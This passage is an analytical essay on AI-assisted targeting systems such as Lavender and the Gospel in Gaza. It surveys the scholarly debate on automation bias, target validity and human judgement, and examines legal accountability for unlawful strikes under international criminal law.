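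Kahn and colleagues also distinguish automation bias from obedience to a bad procedure. If commanders tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than the staff's psychology. If, as reported, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence, training them to resist automation bias would not have solved the problem.

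### Suchman on precision and valid targets

Even an officer with plenty of time works with categories that someone else has chosen. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman considers this the main weakness in the case for AI targeting. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (Suchman, 2025) distinguishes the precision of a weapon from the validity of its target. A guided bomb that lands exactly where the attacker aimed is precise even if it kills a civil defence worker whom the military wrongly listed as a fighter, and better weapons do not correct that kind of error.

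Suchman finds the same problem in how the software is trained. Developers train and test a system on labelled examples, which they call "ground truth". In Project Maven, a US military programme that began by detecting objects in drone video, people labelled 150,000 images by hand in 38 categories. One category was reportedly "ISIS pickup truck". A camera can show a pickup truck, but linking it to ISIS requires a conclusion about the people who use it. Software trained on such labels repeats that conclusion, and is scored as correct when tested against the same labels. An accuracy of 90% may therefore mean only that the system's output matches the military's own judgements nine times out of ten.

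The same objection applies to analysts who use the military's categories without software, so Suchman's argument does not establish that software identifies people less well than analysts do. It shows that an accuracy figure cannot settle whether the targets are lawful. It also explains why an approving officer may not notice the problem, since the officer probably uses the same categories as the system.

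Suchman also argues that the justification for these systems changed in Gaza. Their advocates had promised greater accuracy and therefore better compliance with the law. In an early 2024 essay for the AI Now Institute, Suchman wrote that the aim had become faster destruction, with the Gospel supplying a continuous stream of targets. She quotes the Israeli military's spokesperson, who said about the bombing that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy".

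The spokesperson was describing the bombing campaign, not the software. The military also still defends its tools on grounds of accuracy, and told The Washington Post that they had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". But its former chief of staff had publicly cited the number of targets "the machine" produced each day, which supports Suchman's view that the rate of production had become an important part of the case.

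### Schwarz and Renic on systematic killing

Schwarz and Renic are concerned with what this rate does to the people who approve the targets. In *Inhuman-in-the-loop* they write that "target expansion, not refinement" is the point of such systems. They use the work of Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken moral restraint in mass violence:

- Authorisation: people defer to an authority and take part without really making a decision.
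- Routinisation: the work becomes a series of repeated steps, so people attend to the details and have fewer occasions to ask whether it is right.
- Dehumanisation: people stop seeing the victims as human, and the usual restraints on killing no longer seem to apply.

An officer approving targets could experience all three, assuming that a more senior unit has validated the system, checking one field before going to the next file, and seeing each person as a score.

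Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), develop the argument in relation to autonomous weapons. They agree that rage and fear cause atrocities, but point out that some of the worst were calm and organised. In the Second Boer War, for instance, the British swept the countryside as if on a sporting shoot and measured success by the weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. Renic and Schwarz accept some organisation, since the laws of war also standardise conduct, but object when classifying people and killing them efficiently become the main purpose.

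The Boer War example also shows that an army can kill systematically without computers. Schwarz and Renic accept this and argue that AI intensifies an old process. They rely on historical comparison and press reporting, not observation of Israeli staff. A more direct test would be whether officers rejected a smaller share of proposed targets as the daily number grew, but the Israeli military has published no rejection rates.

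### Heller's objection

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks such critics idealise human judgement. His paper *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) began an exchange with them, which he continued in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He argues that real soldiers are tired, frightened and angry, and that they misjudge probabilities and other people's intentions. He would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers do, and would require the state using it to show this. He sees no moral case for preferring a person if a machine would kill fewer civilians.

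In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic deny that their case depends on people being good in war. They argue that flawed people made the law for other flawed people, who, unlike machines, can at least understand what it means to kill someone. They also accuse Heller of idealising the machine. He cites a company's claim that its product recognises weapons with "nearly 95% certainty", but the product is made for shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic want to compare people with the systems that armies actually use. They cite an account of Project Maven in which operators could approve as many as 80 targets an hour in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'"

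Heller concedes that companies' claims deserve scepticism, but replies that his own prediction could be proved wrong, while his critics do not say what evidence would change their minds. This is a fair criticism of the claim that machines will always do worse. It does not answer the moral objection that a machine should not kill people even if it does better, because that objection does not depend on error rates.

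Heller also argues that distinction mostly depends on visible signs, such as a uniform or raised hands, which a machine can learn to recognise. This argument is less persuasive for Gaza, because Lavender reportedly infers membership from contacts and movements.

Marta Bo, in a reply in the Harvard National Security Journal's *Heller Symposium*, objects to framing the question as humans versus machines, because militaries mostly combine the two. Heller agrees that this combination needs study and that Israel's use of Lavender and the Gospel gives cause for concern, but he considers it an empirical question whether such systems help or hamper the user. He argues that automation bias does harm only when the machine's recommendation is wrong, and that an officer who distrusts a correct recommendation is the greater danger when it is right. He concludes that we want a human in the loop only when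 we cannot trust the machine.

Under Heller's standard, the state has to show that its system performs well enough. Israel has published no such comparison for Lavender, and a reliable one would be hard to make without a set of confirmed civilians to check the system's results against. A lower error rate also may not mean less total harm. Suppose analysts working alone name 100 people, of whom 20 are civilians. With software they name 1,000, of whom 100 are civilians. The error rate has halved, but five times as many civilians are on the list. The software would do better on Heller's comparison, but Schwarz and Renic's concern about scale would remain.

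### Permissive rules or powerful software

Others hold the people who set the rules responsible. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that the technology is problematic, but that how the military uses it is a matter of "human decisions". On this view, commanders chose how many civilian deaths to accept and how certain an identification had to be, and the software carried out those choices. Downey (2025) goes further in *The alibi of AI*, arguing that AI targeting helps exonerate the political decisions behind a war.

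Kahn and colleagues also emphasise the commanders' choices. They think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the way Lavender was used reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. They rely on The Washington Post, but it found that vetting varied widely, so some approvals could still have been hasty.

The rules and the software are hard to separate because each increases the effect of the other. A rule that accepts up to 15 civilian deaths for each junior fighter permits up to 750 if analysts can name 50 fighters, and up to 15,000 if software helps them name 1,000. Under a strict rule, the longer list might lead to few additional strikes. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* takes this middle position, treating the acceptable number of civilian casualties as a military judgement while stating that the software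 sped up targeting. The technology journalist Brian Merchant blames people but also gives the software a part in their decisions, telling +972 Magazine that the problem is not the AI but what it "lets militaries do", which includes giving them a rationale for more violence.

### What humans did and what the technology changed

Klonowska's survey of the expert debate helps explain why the two camps often fail to address each other's arguments. Some experts ask whether people fulfilled their legal duties, with or without AI, while others ask whether the technology interfered with those duties or increased the harm. If an officer approves a name after 20 seconds, the first group would ask whether the officer could feasibly have checked more. The second would ask why there were so many names that each got only 20 seconds, and whether the officer would have examined a colleague's suggestion more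 closely.

Klonowska considers both questions necessary but wants more research on the technology's effects. Experts who treat AI as merely replacing a person in one task may assume the result would have been the same without it. She also warns against romanticising either side, because people have biases and a violent history, and human engineers build the software.

Villar argues that a person's authorisation is not a sufficient safeguard. Her post begins with the AI company Anthropic, which in February 2026 refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons. Villar sees ethical value in this limit, but objects that it suggests authorisation is the central safeguard. A decision-support system selects which features count as relevant, combines them and presents a finished target. The officer sees the result without the context that would show whether the person identified is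 a lawful target. Villar argues that the officer's approval then gives the public a false impression that someone has taken due care.

Villar's claim that approval alone is insufficient is well supported, since an officer can approve a target without examining any evidence. Her further claim that systems which generate targets prevent officers from making a legal assessment is too general. An officer who has the underlying intelligence and enough time can reconstruct the context, and Villar accepts software that only presents information for a person to assess. The Israel Defense Forces' stated rule that analysts examine the intelligence independently would address much of her objection if analysts followed it, but an officer's signature on a target does not show whether they did.

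## Who answers for an unlawful strike

An officer who approves a target without examining it does not escape responsibility by blaming the software. But international law recognises several kinds of responsibility, and each requires different proof:

- State responsibility: a state answers for its armed forces' breaches of international law. It must stop the breach and make reparation. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier had a guilty mind.
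- Individual criminal responsibility: a court can punish a person who commits, orders or assists a war crime. The prosecutor must prove what that person knew and intended.
- Command responsibility: a court can also punish a commander who knew, or should have known, of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

Michael Schmitt writes in his Lieber Institute article that a state is responsible for its soldiers' actions even when they exceed their orders. If a unit skips the independent check that the IDF say they require, Israel cannot cite that requirement as a defense.

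A claim against a state requires a breach, and a reasonable mistake may not be one. But the claim can rest on the failures of a whole organisation, such as an untested system and an overworked review team, without identifying a guilty person.

### The mental element of a war crime

A criminal conviction does require a guilty person. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the attacker must have meant to attack civilians. An operator who sincerely believed a wrong recommendation, and so thought the target was a fighter, may lack that intent.

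Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, ask whether relying on AI-assisted targeting is a reasonable mistake of fact. Article 32 of the Rome Statute is more lenient, because it excludes responsibility for a mistake of fact that negates the mental element, whether or not the mistake is reasonable. Carelessness still matters as evidence, because judges may not believe that an officer with obvious grounds for doubt was sincerely mistaken. The answer can also depend on the court, since the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians.

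A strike on a correctly identified target can also be unlawful. Scharf and Bazzy describe a strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander whom the military located with an experimental AI tool for analysing audio. According to press reports, commanders approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. Scharf and Bazzy think the case illustrates how AI complicates accountability, but the software reportedly helped find the right man. The relevant crime would be launching an attack knowing it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The warnings are evidence of what the commanders knew, regardless of how the tool worked.

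### One strike and four people

Responsibility is harder to assign in a hypothetical case of mistaken identity. An engineer trains a system on data that labels civil defence workers as members of an armed group. A senior officer sets the score above which the system marks people as members, and a test shows that 10% of those marked are civilians. The system marks a civil defence worker. An analyst confirms only that he is male, another officer approves the target, and a strike kills him at home.

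The analyst knew that about one name in ten was wrong, but did not know that this one was. This probably does not meet the ICC's requirement of intent and knowledge. The analyst may have breached the duty to verify the target, but the Rome Statute does not make this breach a war crime by itself.

The approving officer relied on the analyst. Scharf and Bazzy stress that commanders must seek out information reasonably available to them and may not rely unreasonably on subordinates' assurances. An officer who knows that analysts check only a target's sex has little excuse for relying on them. However, command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so if the analyst committed none, the officer cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one.

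The officer who set the threshold acted longest before the strike but knew more about the overall result. Each name has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a list of 100 names has a more than 99.99% chance of including at least one civilian, assuming independent errors. The officer could therefore be practically certain that the list contained civilians, without knowing which names were theirs. The officer could argue that analysts were supposed to remove them, but this defence is much weaker if the officer knew how little the analysts checked. It is unsettled whether a court would treat near-certainty about a list as intent to attack a civilian in a particular strike.

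In *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (Articles of War, 2024), Klaudia Klonowska observes that legal commentary on Gaza has largely neglected the engineers who build targeting systems. Engineers choose the model, decide whose data to label "Hamas operative" and judge whether 90% accuracy in testing is good enough. Their choice of labels can put a person at risk of attack. They may also keep cleaning and relabelling data while the system is in use. Klonowska considers these decisions legally crucial, although they look technical. She suggests that lawyers overlook them partly because the law places its duties on the military, and partly because describing AI as a "black box" hides the people who built it.

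The labels involve a mistake about the law, whereas the analyst was wrong about a fact. Someone who knows what civil defence workers do but thinks they are lawful targets is usually not excused by that mistake. The engineer may only have applied a category that an intelligence officer or lawyer supplied, so an investigator would have to find out who chose it. A prosecutor would also have to prove that this person knew the military would use the system for attacks.

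### Digital subordinates and co-perpetrators

Scharf, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, and his co-author Bazzy think judges can close these gaps by adapting existing doctrines. They propose treating targeting software as a commander's "digital subordinate". A commander must train subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline those who commit them. For software, training would mean designing it to comply with the law of war, testing that it does, and correcting its errors. Intervention would mean monitoring it and being able to stop it. Since nobody can discipline a program, punishment would fall on the people responsible for it. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators, who each control part of the system, as commanders.

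Treating a program as a commander's subordinate is attractive because of the lower mental standard, since a commander can be liable for what he should have known. But a program has no intent and cannot commit a war crime, so the analogy does not change the liability of the commander in the hypothetical case. Scharf and Bazzy themselves cite the scholar Guido Acquaviva's concern that the human-centred wording of the ICC's rule may leave a gap. The rule also requires effective control over subordinates, which an engineer at a contractor lacks because he has no power to prevent or punish what soldiers do.

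Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal treats the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. It draws on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped supply the weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him of contributing to a group's crimes, without finding that he carried them out himself. Scharf and Bazzy argue that someone who knowingly deploys a system with foreseeable risks could be liable on similar grounds.

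The comparison is weak on the mental element. Katanga knew that the fighters he helped intended to attack civilians. He was convicted under Article 25(3)(d), which requires a group with a common criminal purpose and a contributor who either aims to further that purpose or knows of the group's intention. An engineer who expects the military to attack fighters does not meet that standard merely because errors are foreseeable. Scharf and Bazzy at one point extend liability to accessories who "should have known", though they acknowledge in their notes that recklessness and negligence are usually insufficient for international crimes. A defendant would reasonably object that judges were creating a new form of guilt after the event.

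Their factual case is also uneven. They attribute roughly 25,000 deaths to strikes on targets that AI identified, but the military has published no count of such strikes, and the note supporting the figure gives the total number of targets, not deaths.

Scharf and Bazzy still prefer their approach to strict liability, which would allow a conviction without proof of a guilty state of mind. They object that serious crimes carry moral condemnation and should require fault. Other scholars have tried to derive strict liability from "joint criminal enterprise", a doctrine under which the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted members of a criminal plan for further crimes they could have foreseen. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires foreseeability. The Rome Statute does not contain the doctrine's broadest form, which the tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply. Strict liability would also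 need a new treaty, and governments could use the negotiations to weaken the Geneva Conventions.

### Whether existing law is enough

Schmitt sees no need for such constructions. He writes that neither the Gospel nor Lavender relieves analysts of their duty to make reasonable decisions, and that the IDF must ensure that the systems are used lawfully. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) are much more critical of how Israel has used the systems, but they agree that command responsibility applies whatever technology is used.

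On this view, the difficulty with the hypothetical strike is proof and enforcement. The state may have breached its duty to take precautions even if no individual committed a crime. This is a good answer to the claim that AI leaves nobody responsible, but the dead man's family gains little from it unless someone can bring a claim against the state and obtain the evidence.

*Beyond the Headlines* (2024), an Articles of War piece by Tal Mimran and three colleagues, casts doubt on both positions. It describes accountability for battlefield mistakes as "virtually nonexistent", with or without advanced technology. If so, AI did not create the accountability gap, and a doctrine written only for AI would leave most of it open. But existing law is hardly sufficient either, if people are so rarely held accountable under it.

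### What investigators need to see

Mimran and his colleagues add that AI systems' inability to explain their results is likely to affect the duty to investigate alleged violations. An investigator who cannot learn why a system marked the civil defence worker may be unable to tell whether the cause was a bad label, a faulty phone record or a low threshold. Scharf and Bazzy point out that the system may also have changed since the strike, so that nobody can reconstruct how it worked at the time.

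Some of this difficulty comes from the algorithm and some from missing records. Even if no engineer can fully explain a score of 85, the military can save the score, the threshold, the version of the model and the data it used. It can also record what the analyst opened and for how long. Investigators could use these records to answer most questions about the people involved, and engineers could rerun the saved model with one input changed to see how the score changes. Klonowska notes that the law does not explicitly require explainability. Secrecy may be the larger obstacle, since outside investigators cannot use records they cannot see.

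### Proof of genocidal intent

Madeeha Majid, an international lawyer, argues in *Human-in-the-Loop or Human-in-the-Dark?* (December 2025) that the opacity of algorithmic targeting makes genocide harder to prove. Genocide requires a specific intent to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part, which prosecutors can prove from statements and documents or infer from a pattern of conduct. Majid argues that without the logs, training data and reasoning behind the targets, investigators cannot establish whether genocidal intent was present or disguised, and may dismiss unlawful deaths as the result of a malfunction. Intent may also seem absent when the engineer, the commander and the operator who clicked "confirm" each played only a part.

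Majid raises an objection herself. She describes how investigators use satellite images, testimony and location data to reconstruct intent from patterns of destruction, which does not require access to the software. The people whose intent matters most may also be leaders who never used the software. Ben Daniel argues that Israel's prime minister, president and ministers stated their intent openly and that AI supplied only the means. Those statements are available as evidence however opaque the software is, although what they prove is disputed.

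Majid's argument is stronger when the pattern has a competing explanation. Judges at the International Court of Justice have required genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference from a pattern of conduct. A state could argue that its forces were pursuing fighters and that bad data caused the civilian deaths. Logs might then be decisive, since they might show either that officers ignored known errors or that they tried to correct them.

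### What courts and UN bodies have decided

As of early December 2026, no court is publicly known to have ruled on whether the Gospel or Lavender is lawful, or on anyone's responsibility for a strike prepared with either system. The ICC issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister over starvation and attacks on civilians, but its public announcement did not mention targeting software.

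The three-member UN Independent International Commission of Inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It cited the scale of the killing, blocked aid, forced displacement and the destruction of a fertility clinic, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UN inquiry finds Israel committing genocide in Gaza*. Israel rejects the finding, and Al-Monitor (2026) notes that the commission does not speak for the UN. *UN probe accuses Israel of 'extermination' in West Bank* (2026) reports that the commission repeated its conclusion in October 2026. The commission made these findings about Israel's conduct and did not rule on the two systems.

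The UN Commission of Inquiry's findings bear on Majid's argument because the commission inferred intent without the Israeli government's cooperation. *The essence of childhood has been destroyed* (2026) reports that Israel answered none of the commission's 13 requests for information or access. The commission still used interviews, forensic pathology and verified images to name brigades and divisions that may be responsible for particular killings of children. Many of these cases involved snipers, grenades or drones, where investigators can link a unit to a death without knowing how an analyst chose a target. The commission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is also lower than a criminal court's.

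In April 2024, UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts, condemned Israel's use of both systems, according to the OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). That November, a UN special committee of three member states criticised AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. Woodcock and Rehak, in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, conclude that Lavender violates the law of war. None of these statements binds Israel or establishes anyone's guilt.

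### Proposed remedies

Assaad and Dorsey want accountability to start before a military uses a system, with designers making it auditable and lawyers reviewing it repeatedly because software and its uses change. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Scholars disagree about whether this duty binds Israel as customary law. Assaad and Dorsey add that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass such a review, since the main problem is how the military uses them.

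In 2024, Human Rights Watch recommended that no targeting decision rest solely on a machine-learning tool. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva that June, goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states ensure meaningful human control, exclude unreliable or unlawfully gathered data, and require systems to be explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch also wants states to disclose how they use AI and to give victims accessible ways to obtain redress.

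In its briefing, Human Rights Watch argues that a military cannot choose a method that leaves officers less time to verify targets and then use the lack of time as an excuse. This argument would matter for the planned strikes in Gaza, because the military could often have approved fewer targets.

The British organisation Article 36, named after the provision on weapons reviews, makes a similar proposal. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Richard Moyes with Albane Guyot, calls on states to stop using AI to generate or recommend targets until international rules exist. The organisation says those rules should require states to make the systems traceable and disclose the harm they cause. It also says that people should have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems, and that companies should have to protect it.

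Both proposals would rule out a list of names like the one in the hypothetical strike. It is less clear whether they would prohibit Schmitt's example, in which an analyst searches a database for information about an existing suspect. Article 36 objects in one place to AI as "a basis" for target recommendations and in another to AI as the "primary basis" for life and death decisions. The search could fall under the first wording but might be allowed under the second. Schmitt argues that such searches prevent mistakes, which is a reason to settle the wording before imposing a ban. Whichever wording is adopted, traceability would help investigators find the person who chose the label or the threshold, as well as the officer who approved the target.
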